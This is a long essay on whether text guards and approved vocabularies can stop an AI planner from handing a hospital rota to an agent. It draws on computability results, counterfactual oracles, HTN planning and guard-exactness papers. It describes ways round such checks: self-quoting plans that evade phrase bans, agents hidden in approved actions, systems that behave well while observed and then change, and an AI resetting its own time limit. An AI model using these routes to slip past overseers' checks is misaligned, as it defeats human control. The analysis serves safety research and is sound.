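The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in the 1930s. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states it as follows. Let A be any program that takes the text of a program and some further input w. Then there is a program R such that, for every w,

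R(w) behaves like A(⟨R⟩, w),

where ⟨R⟩ is the full text of R. In plain terms, whatever a program can do with another program's text, some program can do with its own.

The proof uses the clerk's trick. Let F be a program that takes the text of any program M and writes a new program that runs M on its own text, calls the result r, and then does A with r and w. Given its own text, F writes a program R that begins by running F on F. Running F on F is what produced R, so the result r is the text of R. Fenner also proves a version for two programs, each of which can obtain its own text and the other's.

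A planner could use this technique to write a plan that gets passed on. The planner would replace the copying instruction with "each quarter, send the latest waits to a rota adviser, with two copies of the next passage, the second in quotation marks", and quote the new instruction after it. The adviser receives the figures and the complete instruction and, if willing to follow it, sends both on three months later. The consultation can continue this way every quarter without mentioning the planner or the plan.

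The theorem guarantees that such programs exist, but not that a planner would find one or that a busy clerk would copy it faithfully. A guard could also easily notice a passage that appears twice. In practice, a phrase like "whoever has best forecast waits" refers to the planner with less effort. But the theorem does show that no list of banned phrases can rule out self-reference while the language can still describe copying and quoting.

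The slides also cover a case in which the inspected text is clean. A compiler is a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson described an altered compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Whenever it compiled clean source code for the compiler itself, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Its maker could throw away the altered source code, and anyone who read the remaining files would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a text filter misses a hospital's habit of calling the planner every Monday, because the habit is stored in whatever carries out the text.

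### The counterfactual oracle

Designers can remove the planner's incentive to be consulted instead of restricting the wording of plans. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Each question has a small random chance of an *erasure*, in which the answer goes to an automatic checker instead of to people. The checker waits for the true outcome and then scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle scores zero and shuts down before anyone sees the answer.

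If F is the true value and o the answer, the score is

I · S(F, o), with S(F, o) = −(F − o)²,

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast.

Suppose the hospital asks the oracle every Monday to forecast Sunday's average wait, and one answer in twenty goes to the checker instead of the staff. The oracle gains nothing from a forecast that alarms the staff into calling every day, because it is scored only in weeks when they did not see its forecast. This protection covers names, descriptions and habits. It holds even for a very capable oracle, as long as it cannot manipulate the checker.

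This has serious drawbacks, however. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, but a plan that nobody reads is never carried out, so it has no outcome to check. The hospital would have to write candidate rotas itself and ask what wait each would produce. In weeks when the forecast is erased, it would also have to run the rota in question without seeing the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medical treatments, which someone must test when an erasure occurs. If one answer in twenty is erased, 52 questions a year yield an average of 2.6 scored answers, so the oracle would learn very slowly from this hospital alone.

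After an erasure, the staff must not ask another oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would have to predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so its answers would then depend on what an oracle tells people.

The counterfactual oracle's forecasts can also be wrong when people read them, because it gives up the accuracy it could gain by influencing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero. But if a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network predicted 6, and the company made 7.8 once investors had seen the prediction. An oracle scored on the answers people read could instead settle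 on 10.5, which would come true only because investors had seen it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) pursues a similar aim through training. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and no training signal depends on the effects of its answers. Developers also must not choose between versions by how well they performed after release. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C · R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are both small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in training rewards, but they do not prove this for any actual system.

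Neither design breaks the loop, because a hospital that always adopts the rota with the best honest forecast is still selecting rotas for their effects. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems outside the paper's scope.

### A limit on calls

The loop ends if the hospital cannot make another call. The supplier could sell an account that allows four calls a year and closes after the fourth. The call counter has to run where neither the planner nor the staff following a plan can reset it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions the possibility that an AI system with a time limit could stop and start its own clock.

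The number of calls also matters because answers that are safe one at a time can be dangerous in combination, as Armstrong and O'Rourke argue. In a related design that limits the length of answers, a list of 32 safe answers gives 1,024 pairs, and a pair may be dangerous even though both of its answers are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow a series of questions only if each answer receives its score before the next question.

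The main drawback of limiting calls is lost feedback. On average, a disruption lasts half a week before the planner can respond if calls are weekly, and six and a half weeks if they are quarterly. The planner also has to achieve its score with fewer corrections, which makes a plan containing step 5 more attractive. A limit on calls therefore needs a matching limit on what other agents may do to the rota. It must also cover every planner of similar ability, or the staff will get around it by opening a second account.

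### Where the ban still helps

A planner with no reason to hide anything may write "ask the planner again every Monday", and the ban catches that with almost no downside. Someone then has to decide in the second week whether to call the planner again. This is a useful check if a manager really makes the decision, but it adds very little if a calendar entry triggers the call automatically.

The ban can also hide useful information. From a sentence like "Consult the planner again if waits rise above 200 minutes", the board learns that the plan depends on further calls. If the guard strikes out the sentence, the plan may still depend on those calls without the board being told. The hospital could let such sentences through, require a manager to sign for every call, and show the board each quarter's thirteen weekly plans side by side. Cancelled leave in one plan looks like a response to a busy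 week, but the board would notice if all thirteen plans cancelled leave.

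## Allowing only an approved vocabulary

A ban still lets the planner use any word that nobody thought to forbid. With a list of approved words, the guard blocks any plan that contains a word not on the list. In Arbital's drug example, each new rule comes too late, but a list of approved substances would exclude all the drugs from the start. The hospital's designers could leave *software*, *agent* and *optimize* off their list, and the list would also exclude technical terms that nobody has coined yet.

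How much the list excludes depends on its entries. They can be single words (*doctor*, *move*, *Monday*), types of action that the planner may combine in any order ("move a shift", "hire a nurse"), or complete plans from which the planner picks one. A guard can check any of these from the text alone. But how much approval determines about what a plan will do can range from almost nothing, for the word *move*, to nearly everything, for a complete plan.

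### Arithmetic with pebbles

Suppose the hospital is extremely strict. Its list contains eleven words (*add, take, one, to, from, jar, if, empty, go, step, stop*) and the ten digits. The executor is a clerk with a shelf of jars and a bag of pebbles, who follows every line literally and shows no initiative. The planner can still write instructions of these forms:

- "Add one to jar 3. Go to step 1."
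- "Take one from jar 2. If empty, go to step 5."
- "Stop."

In *How to Program an Infinite Abacus* (1961), Joachim Lambek proved that these are enough to compute every recursive function, which covers everything a computer can calculate. Each function needs only a fixed number of jars, however large the numbers get. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, independently discovered the same machine, according to McGill University's *An appreciation of Jim Lambek at McGill*. Computer scientists usually call it a *counter machine*.

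Lambek built large programs out of small ones. To move the contents of jar X to jar Y, the clerk takes a pebble from X, adds one to Y, and repeats this until X is empty. To copy X, the clerk first moves its contents to a spare jar T. The clerk then empties T one pebble at a time, adding one pebble to X and one to Y for each pebble removed. If X held 7 pebbles at the start, X and Y both hold 7 at the end. The proof converts each of the six rules for constructing recursive functions into a program of this kind, so a program is no more complicated than the derivation of the function it computes.

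The clerk can also compare two numbers. Suppose jar 1 holds 7 pebbles and jar 2 holds 5, and the plan begins:

1. Take one from jar 1. If empty, go to step 3.
2. Take one from jar 2. If empty, go to step 4. Go to step 1.

After five rounds, jar 2 is empty and jar 1 holds 2 pebbles. In the sixth round the clerk takes another pebble from jar 1, finds jar 2 empty, and goes to step 4. So the clerk reaches step 4 only if jar 2 started with fewer pebbles. If the jars started with the same number, the clerk finds jar 1 empty first and goes to step 3.

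If each pebble stands for half an hour of waiting, the current rota's average wait of 210 minutes is 7 pebbles, and a trial rota's average of 150 minutes is 5. Step 4 starts the instructions for keeping the trial rota, and step 3 starts those for going back to the old one. The clerk has carried out the central step of an optimizer, keeping the better rota, without knowing what the pebbles mean.

The rest of the optimizer needs no new words. Jar 3 holds the hour at which the doctors' second shift starts. The clerk adds a pebble to try starting the shift an hour later, or removes one to try an hour earlier. Under the plan, the clerk copies both waits before comparing them, because the comparison empties the jars, and undoes any change that did not shorten the wait. Over the weeks, the clerk and the jars search for a good starting hour. They would settle on a different one if the queue responded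 differently, so together they are an agent by the definition used so far.

The jars affect patients only through two links to the hospital. Somebody has to fill jar 2 from the waiting-time report each Monday, and somebody has to start the shift at the hour shown by jar 3. The hospital can stop the program from steering the queue by cutting either link, but shrinking the vocabulary further does not help while both remain. Amer and colleagues point out that restricting the format of programs does not make their behaviour decidable if the programs can still compute the same things. Lambek noted that no program on his abacus can decide, for every other program on it, whether that program computes a function at all. Rice's theorem extends this difficulty to almost any question about what programs do.

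### A thousand ordinary words

The pebble program shows that instructions written from a short list of words can produce an optimizer even when a literal-minded clerk carries them out. But it is far too slow and odd for a planner to prefer it in practice. A realistic list would contain perhaps a thousand everyday words, and the plans would be read by nurses, contractors and AI agents who understand what they read, so the planner could write something much shorter.

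Basic English, a simplified English that the British writer C. K. Ogden published in 1930, has 850 words. They are enough to restate step 5 of the hospital plan as "Have a machine make changes in the hours of work till the waiting is short enough". In *Thing Explainer* (2015), the cartoonist Randall Munroe explained jet engines and nuclear power stations using only the thousand most common English words. Explaining a reactor is easier than building one, so his book doesn't show that a small vocabulary can express every detail, but a planner that delegates can leave the details to the executor.

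There are also far too many combinations to check. A thousand words can form 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of 20 words. A guard that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷. Most of the sequences are nonsense, but even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, 10³⁰ would remain. Some of these would differ only in their synonyms, and the choice of synonym could itself carry a code.

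A length limit makes perfect checking possible in theory. Amer and his co-authors point out that only finitely many texts fit within any limit, so a guard with a complete list of the forbidden ones would make no mistakes. For an undecidable policy, though, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every limit. Such a list may exist for plans of up to 20 words, but a hospital that does not have the list cannot use it to check plans.

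The designers might try to remove dangerous words such as *until*, *keep* and *again*, so that no plan can describe a loop. "Make the waits short" would still pass. It doesn't describe a loop, but the contractor who reads it supplies one by trying something, looking at the result and trying something else. If the designers also delete *make*, *waits* and *short*, the planner can use *get*, *queue* and *small*. The designers can't delete every word for waits, because a plan for reducing waits has to mention them somehow.

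### Approved actions

The designers could instead list the allowed actions and record what each one does. Researchers in automated planning have used languages that do this since STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. STRIPS describes the world as a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. The action "open the minor injuries desk" might require two free nurses, add the fact that the desk is open, and delete the fact that those nurses are free. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current facts to the desired ones.

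Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, describe such actions as atomic and say they always have the same effect on the world. This makes a list of actions better than a list of words. The word *open* can appear in many sentences with different consequences, but "open the minor injuries desk" has one entry with one stated effect, which the board can read before approving it. The planner cannot build a rota system unless somebody has added that action to the list.

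Hospitals buy in outside work, so somebody will probably add an action for it to the approved list. Suppose that action is "engage contractor", which requires a budget and has the effect "waits are below 120 minutes". In the planning language, it has the same form as the entry for the desk, with one fact required and another added. The entry does not record whether the contractor supplies two nurses or installs software that cancels everyone's leave. The stated effect is only the designers' prediction of the result, and the contractor chooses the means. Step 5 is now a single approved symbol, so a guard that checks plans against the list will always pass it.

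A later family of planning languages gives designers some control over how a plan reaches its goal. In a *hierarchical task network*, or HTN, a planner starts with tasks that nobody can carry out directly, such as "shorten the morning queue". The designers write *methods*, which replace a task with smaller tasks, and the planner applies them until only basic actions remain. Erol and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be in New York and has no driving licence. A STRIPS planner might schedule driving lessons, a test and then the drive. An HTN designer can write a method that allows driving only if the traveller already has a licence.

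The hospital could use methods to control how the planner shortens the morning queue. If the only method for that task moves a shift and opens a desk, no plan for it can cancel leave. But a method may also contain tasks that have their own methods, including the task it is meant to carry out. For example, "review the rota" might expand to "change one shift, then review the rota", which creates a loop even though the designers removed loops from the vocabulary.

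### Why nested tasks are hard to check

Erol and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. This holds even if the tasks have no variables, no list of tasks has more than two entries, and every method fixes the order of its subtasks. A search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but if there is none it may run forever.

The result is surprising because a problem without variables has only finitely many states. If the aim is only to reach a certain state, a planner can cut out any part of a plan that returns to an earlier state, so it has only finitely many plans to check. But a compound task may require going through the same state many times, as in a round trip, so the planner can't cut out those parts.

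The proof uses grammars, which are sets of rules for expanding symbols into strings of letters. It turns two grammars into two tasks whose basic actions must alternate. Each action from the first task posts a letter, and the next action from the second must remove that letter. A complete plan therefore spells a string that both grammars can produce, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of grammars whether such a string exists.

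Counters can also be hidden in actions that don't look like arithmetic. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) deals with planning in which actions change what agents know. It represents the values of two counters as chains of possible situations, and uses them to encode the question of whether a two-counter machine ever stops, which is undecidable.

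These theorems concern whether a plan exists, not whether a finished plan contains an agent. A guard can quickly check a finished list of basic actions against the approved list. The theorems become relevant if the planner hands over unexpanded tasks for the staff to expand with approved methods. Suppose "cancel all leave" is on the list for emergencies, and the planner places it after two such tasks. The staff can reach that line only if both tasks can be completed. Deciding whether they can is the same problem as deciding whether a plan exists, so approving every action and method does not show whether the staff can reach the line.

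Erol and colleagues found several restrictions that make the problem decidable. The costs below are for problems without variables.

| Restriction | What it means for the hospital | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | Staff may nest tasks and switch between them freely | No algorithm works in every case |
| No task can lead back to itself | A review of the rota cannot include another review | Always possible |
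| All tasks have a fixed order | Staff finish one task before starting the next | At most exponential time |
| At most one unexpanded task at a time, in a fixed position relative to the other tasks | Only one open-ended job is ever outstanding | Polynomial memory, but possibly very long running times |
| Only basic actions, in a fixed order | A plain list of instructions | Polynomial time |

These restrictions are easy to break by accident. In *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, Tang and Bercher (2026) took a strict version of the rule on unexpanded tasks, in which the one unexpanded task must come last, and relaxed it in two ways. One change lets each method put the unexpanded task either first or last. The other keeps the strict rule for methods but lets the planner start from any collection of tasks in any order. Either change alone leaves the problem as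 hard as before, but the two together make it undecidable, even if the planner starts with only two tasks. A committee that reviewed the changes separately could therefore correctly prove each one harmless and approve both.

Tang and Bercher also found that recent papers cite Erol and his co-authors for the result but define this restriction more narrowly than the original paper did. They suggest that the confusion came from the original paper, where a note in a table put the unexpanded task after all the others.

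A planning problem can be decidable and still allow unsafe plans. Geier and Bercher (2011) showed in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that the problem becomes decidable if the planner may insert extra tasks that no method calls for. But designers then lose control over the means. The planner could put the driving lessons back in, unless the designer had excluded them in some other way.

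### Limits that work, and what they cost

Approved lists become useful when they limit what a plan can do as well as how it is written. The simplest limit is to forbid loops. If every line in the pebble plan could send the clerk only to a later line, the clerk would carry out each line at most once. A plan of thirty lines would then end within thirty steps, so a guard could try it out in advance. Amer and colleagues note that checking for harmful actions is decidable whenever one can compute from a program's text how many steps it will take, because the guard can run it.

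The planner would then have to write two new lines for every half hour of waiting it might need to compare. The search for a better starting hour would last only as many weeks as the plan had spelled out. A fixed list of steps also works badly when something unexpected happens, such as influenza or a broken scanner.

A trial run also works only if the guard knows what each step does. The guard can simulate taking a pebble from a jar but not "engage contractor", because the contractor has not yet decided what to do. Without a limit on the contractor, a one-line plan with no loops can start a search that lasts for years.

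Fixed parameters provide such a limit. Instead of "engage contractor", the list could contain "hire one to four agency nurses for one to fourteen days". This entry has 56 versions, and the board can consider the most extreme ones before approving it. "Move one of the four shifts by one hour in either direction" has eight. Both entries let the planner respond to a bad week if someone asks it again. Each blank must accept only a number or a choice from a short list, because an entry such as "engage contractor to [task]" would let the planner write any instruction in the blank.

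Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) propose an extreme version of this approach in *LLM Censorship*. They wanted to stop people from extracting harmful text from language models, and they distrusted word filters, partly because a misspelled word gets past a filter and keeps its meaning. They proposed a fairly small collection of approved outputs, called *prompt templates*, with gaps for details. One template for an email assistant is a request to schedule a meeting with certain people at a certain date and time. A language model may choose a template but cannot write a new one.

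The designers can examine every template in advance and, if another model or a tool will receive it, check what it would make that model or tool do. Glukhov and colleagues want each template to be acceptable whatever goes into its gaps, which is a demanding condition. One of their examples is an email summary reporting that a sender "assigns [Task/Action]" with a deadline. That is fine if a person reads the summary for information. But if an AI agent treats it as a task to carry out, and the gap contains "get waits below 120 minutes", the approved template delegates as openly as step 5 did. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this type of danger and store the contents of the gaps separately, so that only tools that do not confuse data with instructions need to handle them.

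Restricting a model to a menu of outputs makes it much less useful, because the menu excludes most harmless texts as well as the harmful ones. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a lookup table could replace the model if users also had to choose their requests from a menu and the model always gave the same answer to the same request. With a menu of 200 rota plans, the hospital's planner could still usefully pick the one that best fits next month's forecast. But it could not produce a plan that nobody on the board had thought of, which is the main reason for having a planner.

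Approving single entries also leaves their combinations unchecked. If the hospital picks one of its 200 plans each quarter, there are 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, possible sequences a year. A plan that borrows nurses from the wards may be safe once but harmful if it is used four times in a row. Glukhov and colleagues say that a provider could in principle verify every combination up to some length, but that there may be too many to check with reasonable effort. A limit on totals, such as forty borrowed shifts a year, would be much easier to check than every sequence.

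### What the board has to judge

A short list can still be dangerous. The eleven words of the pebble plan are enough to describe an optimizer, and a menu whose only entry is step 5 is dangerous. A menu with thousands of entries can be harmless if each one moves a single shift by an hour and a yearly limit applies to the total. Whoever approves an entry has to work out what it would cause at this hospital, including who would make which decisions. The guard can then enforce that judgement by comparing texts, which it does well.

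The judgement can also go out of date. Suppose the board approves "install the supplier's current rota package with its default settings" in January, when the default is a fixed timetable. In June the supplier changes the default to a program that searches for the shortest queue. The wording has not changed, so the guard still passes the entry. The board could approve a numbered version of the package instead, and require a new approval for each update.

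## Asking a program to detect agents in plans

The designers might give the board's job of judging plans to a program. This guard would ignore the wording of plans. For any plan the planner writes, it would predict what would happen if the hospital carried it out, and block the plan if an agent would end up running. It would block Step 5, the paragraph about Mondays and the pebble program, because each puts an agent in charge of the rota.

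No program can detect agents in every plan without mistakes. The proof goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can tell for every computation whether it ever finishes, and to Henry Gordon Rice, who extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. How much this limit matters to a hospital is less clear.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any computation, whether it finishes. "Add up the numbers from 1 to 100" finishes quickly. "Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes" finishes only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is.

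Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program finishes or runs forever. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program D that can obtain its own text. D passes this text to H and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "finishes", D loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument against a program that is supposed to certify AI systems. The paper describes an adversarial system that runs the certifier on its own code, misbehaves if the certifier passes it, and behaves well if the certifier fails it.

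Rice's theorem is about the function that a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input on which it finishes. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can read the text of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether that program's function has the property. One such property is giving the answer 0 for at least one input.

A hospital plan, however, acts while it runs and may never return a final output. Amer and colleagues therefore restate the theorem for actions. They call the sequence of actions a program performs its *trace*, and define its *behaviour* as the trace it produces for each possible input. A policy is *behavioural* if, whenever two programs have the same behaviour, it permits both or forbids both. In their version of the theorem, if a behavioural policy permits some programs and forbids others, no algorithm can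 decide for every program whether it complies.

### The proof for plans

Let O be the rota optimizer that step 5 might produce, and let e be any computation. The planner can write this plan:

1. Have a computer that is cut off from the hospital's other systems carry out e.
2. If e finishes, start O.

The plan runs an optimizer exactly when e halts. If e halts, the staff reach the second line and O starts. Otherwise, they wait forever and no agent runs.

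Suppose a guard judged every plan correctly. Anyone who wanted to know whether a computation halts could put it into this plan, give the plan to the guard, and learn the answer from the verdict. The guard would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This holds whether the guard is a list of rules, a language model or a superintelligent AI, as long as it runs on a computer.

The argument also applies to rules that make an action mandatory. If a rule requires every plan to eventually open the minor injuries desk, a plan with "open the desk" in place of "start O" complies exactly when e halts.

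The proof assumes that the staff and the computer follow the plan exactly, however long it takes. A real clerk would give up on e after a week or two. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages to an instructable recipient, who carries out any encoded program faithfully, and they note that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The proof also assumes that running e is harmless. If e sent emails to the wards while it ran, or was itself an agent, the plan might break the rule even if e never finished.

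### A lookup table and a search

Suppose two programs each read Monday's waiting-time report and set the starting hour of Tuesday's second shift. One predicts the wait for every possible hour and picks the hour with the shortest wait. The other looks up the answer in a prepared table with a row for every possible report. They always choose the same hour, but only the first searches for the best option. "This plan contains an optimizer" may therefore be true or false of the same behaviour, depending on what the sentence means.

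If it means that the plan behaves like an optimizer, the table and the search get the same verdict, and Rice's theorem applies. This version matters most to patients, because their waits depend on the shifts and not on how a program chose them.

If it means that some computer runs a search at some point, Rice's theorem does not apply, because the two programs behave alike and yet differ in this respect. The proof for plans may still apply if e does not itself count as a search, because the two-line plan then runs a search, the one in O, exactly when e halts. Under the definition of an agent used so far, e does not count, because it takes no action for the sake of its effect on a goal. But under a broader definition that counts every search, the computation about even numbers would count, because it searches for a number of a certain kind. The plan would then contain a search even if e never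 finished, and the proof would fail.

The sentence could also mean only that the optimizer's program appears somewhere in the text. A guard can check for a known program by comparing texts, but the answer is of little use because the two-line plan includes O whether or not O ever starts.

In practice, the table and the search are easier to tell apart than this suggests. If waits are rounded to ten minutes and the maximum is 240 minutes, the table for one report has 24 rows. A table with a row for every possible year of weekly reports would need 24⁵² rows, or about 6 × 10⁷¹. A plan of a few pages that covers all those histories must calculate its answers by some rule, although the rule might be as simple as a thermostat's.

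### Fox's objection

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) bases a general objection on the difference between what a machine does and how it does it. Fox calls a trait *semantic* if every machine that computes the same function shares it, and *syntactic* otherwise. Running time and memory use therefore count as syntactic, even though nobody can simply read them off a program's text. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a semantic trait that some machines have and others lack. The theorem does not cover syntactic traits, and some of them, such as having exactly five internal states, are easy to decide.

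Fox argues that many traits people want from AI are syntactic. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, however good its answers were, so intelligence seems to depend on speed as well as output. Containment also depends on more than output. A machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give an innocent answer. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, even though a machine that never wrote it down would give the same output. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not show that containment is undecidable, but grants that it would if containment meant only that the outputs do no harm.

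This fairly corrects anyone who applies Rice's theorem to every property of a machine. But it does not show that a guard could detect syntactic traits, and Fox does not claim that it does. Whether a plan ever reaches its last line is a syntactic trait, because it depends on how the plan is written, and the two-line plan shows that no algorithm can decide it. Fox also offers a proof that some syntactic traits are undecidable. The conclusion is correct, but the proof has a gap because it assumes a separate decision procedure for each number of states and then uses a single procedure for all of them.

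Limiting response time does not make the guard reliable either. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, study robots that run forever and must respond to every input within a fixed number of instructions. An idle robot can carry out a few steps of a hidden computation in each cycle while reporting that it has nothing to do. If the computation finishes, the robot starts to behave like a different robot. Predicting whether this will happen would require solving the halting problem, even though the robot always responds on time.

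From this, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen derive a version of Rice's theorem for robots. It holds under mild conditions, mainly that a run that breaks a rule would still break it if the robot idled first. They also argue that observing a robot for a limited time cannot establish whether it will break a rule if the robot can keep track of what the observer has found. A rota program could likewise return an unchanged rota every Monday during a trial period and start optimizing afterwards.

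### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues ask which policies a guard could enforce perfectly. They call a guard *permissive* if it passes every permitted text, and *exact* if it is both sound and permissive. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, and permissiveness alone by passing everything.

The main theorem assumes a language model that can produce any finite text. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden. If the policy is decidable, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can try prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces that text, then run the guard on it. The guard's verdict answers the question, so the policy is decidable.

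For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could add a correction for each one, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. Every sound guard therefore blocks infinitely many permitted texts, and every permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones. Randomising the guard doesn't help, because any randomised guard misjudges some text with a probability of at least one half.

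Amer and colleagues apply the theorem to several policies:

| What the policy forbids | Can a guard be exact? |
|---|---|
| Phrases from a fixed list | Yes, by comparing texts |
| Every false sentence about adding and multiplying whole numbers, but no true one | No |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes, by running them for that long |
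| Messages that lead an exact instruction-follower to a harmful action | No |

The negative results hold as long as the planner can write the texts used in the proof, even if it cannot write every possible text, and the two-line plan is short apart from e. The paper is a preprint marked version 0.1, but it rests on well-established theorems and its proofs are short enough for a reader to check. Amer and colleagues describe several of its results as close to known ones.

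### Arbitrary plans and particular plans

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made the best-known use of this mathematics in AI safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. Deciding whether the program is harmful would mean deciding whether the computation halts, so no algorithm can do it in every case. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as the program's input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise.

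They dismiss formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They argue that it works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and the whole world as its input. They also state Rice's theorem too broadly, as though it covered every non-trivial property of a machine, including its number of states.

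Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers can write code that is easy to verify, and they could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that a complex program may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

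The reply is right about the theorem, and its point also holds for plans. Steps 1 to 4 of the hospital plan contain no unexplained computation, and a person can see roughly what each would do. A plan that required staff to wait for an unexplained computation before switching on an optimizer would alarm a hospital's board. The theorem gives no reason to think that a planner would write such a plan, or that the plans it does write are hard to judge.

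But a hospital's guard has to assess every plan it is given. Engineers who verify software usually write it with verification in mind and rewrite any part they cannot prove correct. A planner that ranks plans by predicted waits does not favor plans that can be verified. CSER's argument therefore supports requiring plans that someone can check more than it supports a guard that has to assess any plan.

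### Deadlines and finite machines

The halting proof also assumes unlimited time, which no hospital has. The board has little reason to care whether an optimizer would start in a million years. If the board asks only whether O would start within ten years, the question becomes decidable, because the guard can run e for as many steps as a computer can perform in that time.

The difficulty is then the time the check takes. For some computations the guard has no method much faster than running them, so checking a plan that waits nine years before starting O could take about nine years on similar hardware. The guard could block anything it has not resolved within an hour, but it would no longer be exact.

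Limiting the length of plans does not usefully limit the waiting time. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a Turing machine with five states and two symbols that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The record machine with six states has only twelve rules and stops after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. A plan that ran this machine and then started O would fit on a postcard, but it would not start O within the lifetime of the universe. A guard that checked the plan by running the machine could not determine in that time whether the machine stops.

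Melo and colleagues build on the fact that many AI systems always halt. An ordinary neural network gives an answer after a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and one could in principle check the answer to each. Suppose that a rota network reads whether the queue was short, medium, long or very long in each of the 168 hours of a week. Its input has 336 bits, so there are about 10¹⁰¹ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues accept that a decidable check may take too many steps to run, and they suggest designing systems for which a check takes about 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

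Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the problem. Checking one fixed machine is possible but can take impractically long in the worst case, and checking a property for all finite machines at once is undecidable. The paper draws sweeping conclusions about general AI from this. But a hospital needs to check only the computers and staff it has, and to check again when they change.

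### Average error and selection

Amer and colleagues stress that a guard can make infinitely many errors while its average error is as close to zero as one likes, so the theorems do not show that a guard will often be wrong. For any fixed distribution of texts, some finite set contains nearly all the texts that occur. A guard that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it rarely blocks anything useful. However, someone still has to find out which members are permitted, and no single algorithm can do that for every such set.

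A low average error is little assurance if something selects the texts on which the guard fails. Suppose the planner generates 50,000 candidate plans, of which 500 hide an agent. The guard catches 99 per cent of those 500 and never blocks a harmless plan. Five bad plans get through, so the guard is wrong about one plan in 10,000. If the planner picked a candidate at random, the hospital could reasonably accept that risk. But it returns the passing plan with the shortest predicted wait. If plans with an agent score best because the agent can respond to surprises, the board receives one of the five.

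Amer and colleagues give a formula for this kind of loss. If an adversary makes a share α of the requests, gets a forbidden text past the guard with probability σ, and thereby causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per request is at least

α · σ · λ,

whatever the guard's average error. They have in mind people who try to outwit a filter. In the hospital, ranking the plans has the same effect without anyone intending it: α is 1, because the planner ranks the candidates for every request, and σ is close to 1. A test of the guard should therefore measure its errors on the plans that the planner ranks highest, since a random sample would be far too reassuring.

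### Guards that block too much

The hospital could keep soundness by giving up permissiveness. A simple rule would block every plan that includes a computation without a time limit. This rule blocks the two-line plan for every e, including the many values of e for which the plan is harmless. It also blocks a plan that tells a clerk to keep sorting a list until it is in order.

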